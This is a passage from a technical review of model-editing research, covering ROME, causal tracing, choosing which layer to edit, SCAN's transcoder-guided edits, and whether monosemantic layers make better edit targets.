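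For each fact, they used ROME to insert a false answer at nine of the model's layers, numbering all the layers from 1 to 28. Their main success measure, the rewrite score, is the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the maximum possible increase. They expressed tracing results similarly. For example, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring part of the model raised it to 0.4, the tracing effect would be 0.399/0.922, or 43%.

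At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in success each factor could explain:

| Measure of success | Layer edited | Tracing effect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt gives the new answer | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
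| Rephrased prompts give the new answer | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Similar subjects are unaffected | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Tracing was also uninformative in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and for the 74 facts that it located in only a few layers. Hase and colleagues then tried edits that should resemble tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact or making the model recall it despite noise in the subject's name. The tracing effect explained at most 3.2% of the variance in rewrite scores beyond what the choice of layer explained.

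The choice of layer is less delicate than the figure of 94.7% makes it seem. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The reported prediction errors imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. If eight layers averaged 0.98 and the last averaged zero, the standard deviation would be 0.31, so the failure of the last layer can account for nearly all of the effect.

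Editing the last layer would fail because ROME changes the output at the subject's last token, and only attention in a later layer can carry that change to the end of the prompt. At layer 25, three layers remain, which is evidently enough.

High scores at the other layers also left little variation for tracing to explain. Results on rephrased prompts varied more, which makes them a better test, but tracing was barely more useful there.

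The main reason to edit a layer with monosemantic units is to avoid disturbing other knowledge, but the choice of layer explained only about 1% of the variance in effects on similar subjects (last row of the table). If layers differ much in monosemanticity, the differences apparently had little influence on this kind of side effect. Other side effects did depend on the layer. Editing later layers generally preserved the model's description of the edited subject better, but editing early and middle layers did better on most other measures. The best layer therefore depends partly on which side effects are most important to avoid.

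Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, even if only some do. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. This fits the earlier suggestion that the middle layers are interchangeable. It also means that a successful edit in one layer is not evidence that the fact was originally stored there.

### Is one layer enough for every fact?

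If tracing doesn't find the best layer, researchers could try each one. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, did this with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, in three models. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best on average. The table shows how accurately the edited models gave the new answer:

| Test set | Choice of layer | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
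|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSRE | Best for each fact | 100.0% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| ZSRE | One fixed layer | 99.9% | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| WikiBio | Best for each fact | 89.0% | 100.0% | 93.0% |
| WikiBio | One fixed layer | 82.6% | 99.1% | 85.4% |
| WikiRecent | Best for each fact | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| WikiRecent | One fixed layer | 98.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

Editing every fact at the same fixed layer usually came within about two percentage points of editing each fact at its best layer. The real gap may be smaller, because picking the best of many layers for each fact favors lucky results. Choosing a layer by causal tracing was much worse on WikiBio, scoring 68.9% in GPT-2 XL and 68.2% in Gemma3-12B. The best fixed layer differed between models, but researchers could usually find a good one using a separate set of facts.

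This differs from steering, where using the best layer for each question would have raised steerability by more than half. A likely reason is that ROME calculates a new value for each fact at whichever layer it edits, while mean-difference steering adds the same vector for every prompt. If the change can adapt to the layer, the choice of layer should matter less.

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues also developed Layer Gradient Analysis. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly each layer connects the model's existing answer with the new one, and averages the results over a practice set of facts. Editing the layers found with this method worked better than editing those found with causal tracing or an earlier gradient method. A layer can be a good place to insert a new answer without having stored the old one, so the existence of such layers doesn't imply that knowledge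 is unevenly distributed, although Datta and colleagues suggest it does.

Other researchers still choose a layer for each fact. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that finds the layer whose neurons respond most strongly to the fact, measured by the length of the activation vector, and edits that layer and its two neighbours. Some layers have larger activations than others whatever the input, so without a correction this rule could keep choosing the same layers. It also selects only for strong responses, and a polysemantic layer can respond as strongly as a monosemantic one.

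### Edits guided by sparse features

Some newer methods use monosemantic features to decide what to change. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. For each fact, SCAN does the following:

1. Record which transcoder features are active in every layer.
2. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the old answer, both directly and through other features.
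3. Keep the most influential features that are active at the last token of the subject.
4. Adjust the output directions of those features until the model gives the new answer.
5. On later prompts, apply the edit only if the influential features overlap enough with the stored ones.

SCAN includes indirect effects in the second step by multiplying the effects along each path and adding the products. If feature A directly affects the answer by 0.1 and feature B by 0.5, and B affects the answer by 0.4, then A's total effect is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. Overlap in the last step is the number of features the two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the stored features are A, B, C and D and the new prompt has B, C, D and E, the overlap is 3/5.

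After 1,000 successive edits, SCAN did better than MEMIT and five other methods on nearly every measure in Gemma2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B. The models' scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics held up even after 3,000 edits. SCAN does not require choosing a single layer, because the influential features can come from any layer.

Liu and colleagues argue that monosemantic features keep an edit from spreading to unrelated concepts. But SCAN also leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies an edit only when a prompt matches, which would protect other knowledge even if the features were polysemantic. Two of the competing methods also leave the original weights unchanged, so that alone can't explain SCAN's success. Researchers could isolate the benefit of monosemanticity by keeping the same matching step and editing an equal number of less interpretable units.

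Features can also guide permanent changes to weights. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) describes an edit meant to reduce a jet classifier's response to neutral particles below a certain threshold. The researchers identified three attention heads that read these particles and trained an SAE on the input to each. One feature fired on 99% of such particles in one dataset but on only 0.8% of the ordinary neutral particles in another. Removing the corresponding directions from the three heads' weights changed just 1,533 parameters and did not change accuracy on unmodified jets. The feature determined the direction of the edit, but the researchers had chosen the heads beforehand.

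### Readability, storage and influence

The reasons for choosing a layer often mix up three different properties:

| Property | What it means | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable units | Single neurons or features have a clear meaning | Explanation scores, intruder detection |
| Stored information | The layer supplies information needed for the answer | Causal tracing |
| Downstream influence | Later layers can turn a change into a different answer | Changing the layer and measuring the output |

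A layer can have one of these properties without the others. Changing the output of GPT-J's last layer at the subject's last token can't affect a prediction at a later token, however monosemantic that layer's neurons are. ROME can override a fact at layer 6 even if tracing suggests that the model retrieves it at layer 18. In GPT-2 XL, swapping the first layer's neurons has a large effect partly because every later layer depends on them.

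Causal tracing depends on downstream influence, because restoring an activation helps only if later layers use it. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports that tracing scored the first of two feed-forward blocks in a toy model higher than the second, and treats this as support for editing the first. But no attention layer follows the second block to carry its output to later tokens, so at any token before the last it would score zero regardless of what it stored.

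Features' readability and influence may also vary differently with depth. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used model weights to study SAE features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. In models that use the same matrix to read and write tokens, features with a recognisable meaning were more common in the early and late layers than in the middle, while features' involvement in attention peaked in the middle layers. Since edits to facts rely on attention to carry the change forward, the middle layers could be good places for such edits even if their features are harder to read.

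None of these studies measured monosemanticity and the success of edits in the same layers. Different groups have measured both in GPT-2 XL, which allows a rough comparison. Its neurons' explanation scores generally fall with depth and are about average by layer 10, but ROME worked best on rephrased questions at layer 18. The layers with the highest explanation scores are therefore probably not the best to edit. This is weak evidence, because explanation scores are a poor guide to what neurons do. Comparing better measures of monosemanticity with the success of edits at every layer of GPT-2 XL would take fairly little compute and would be a useful next step.
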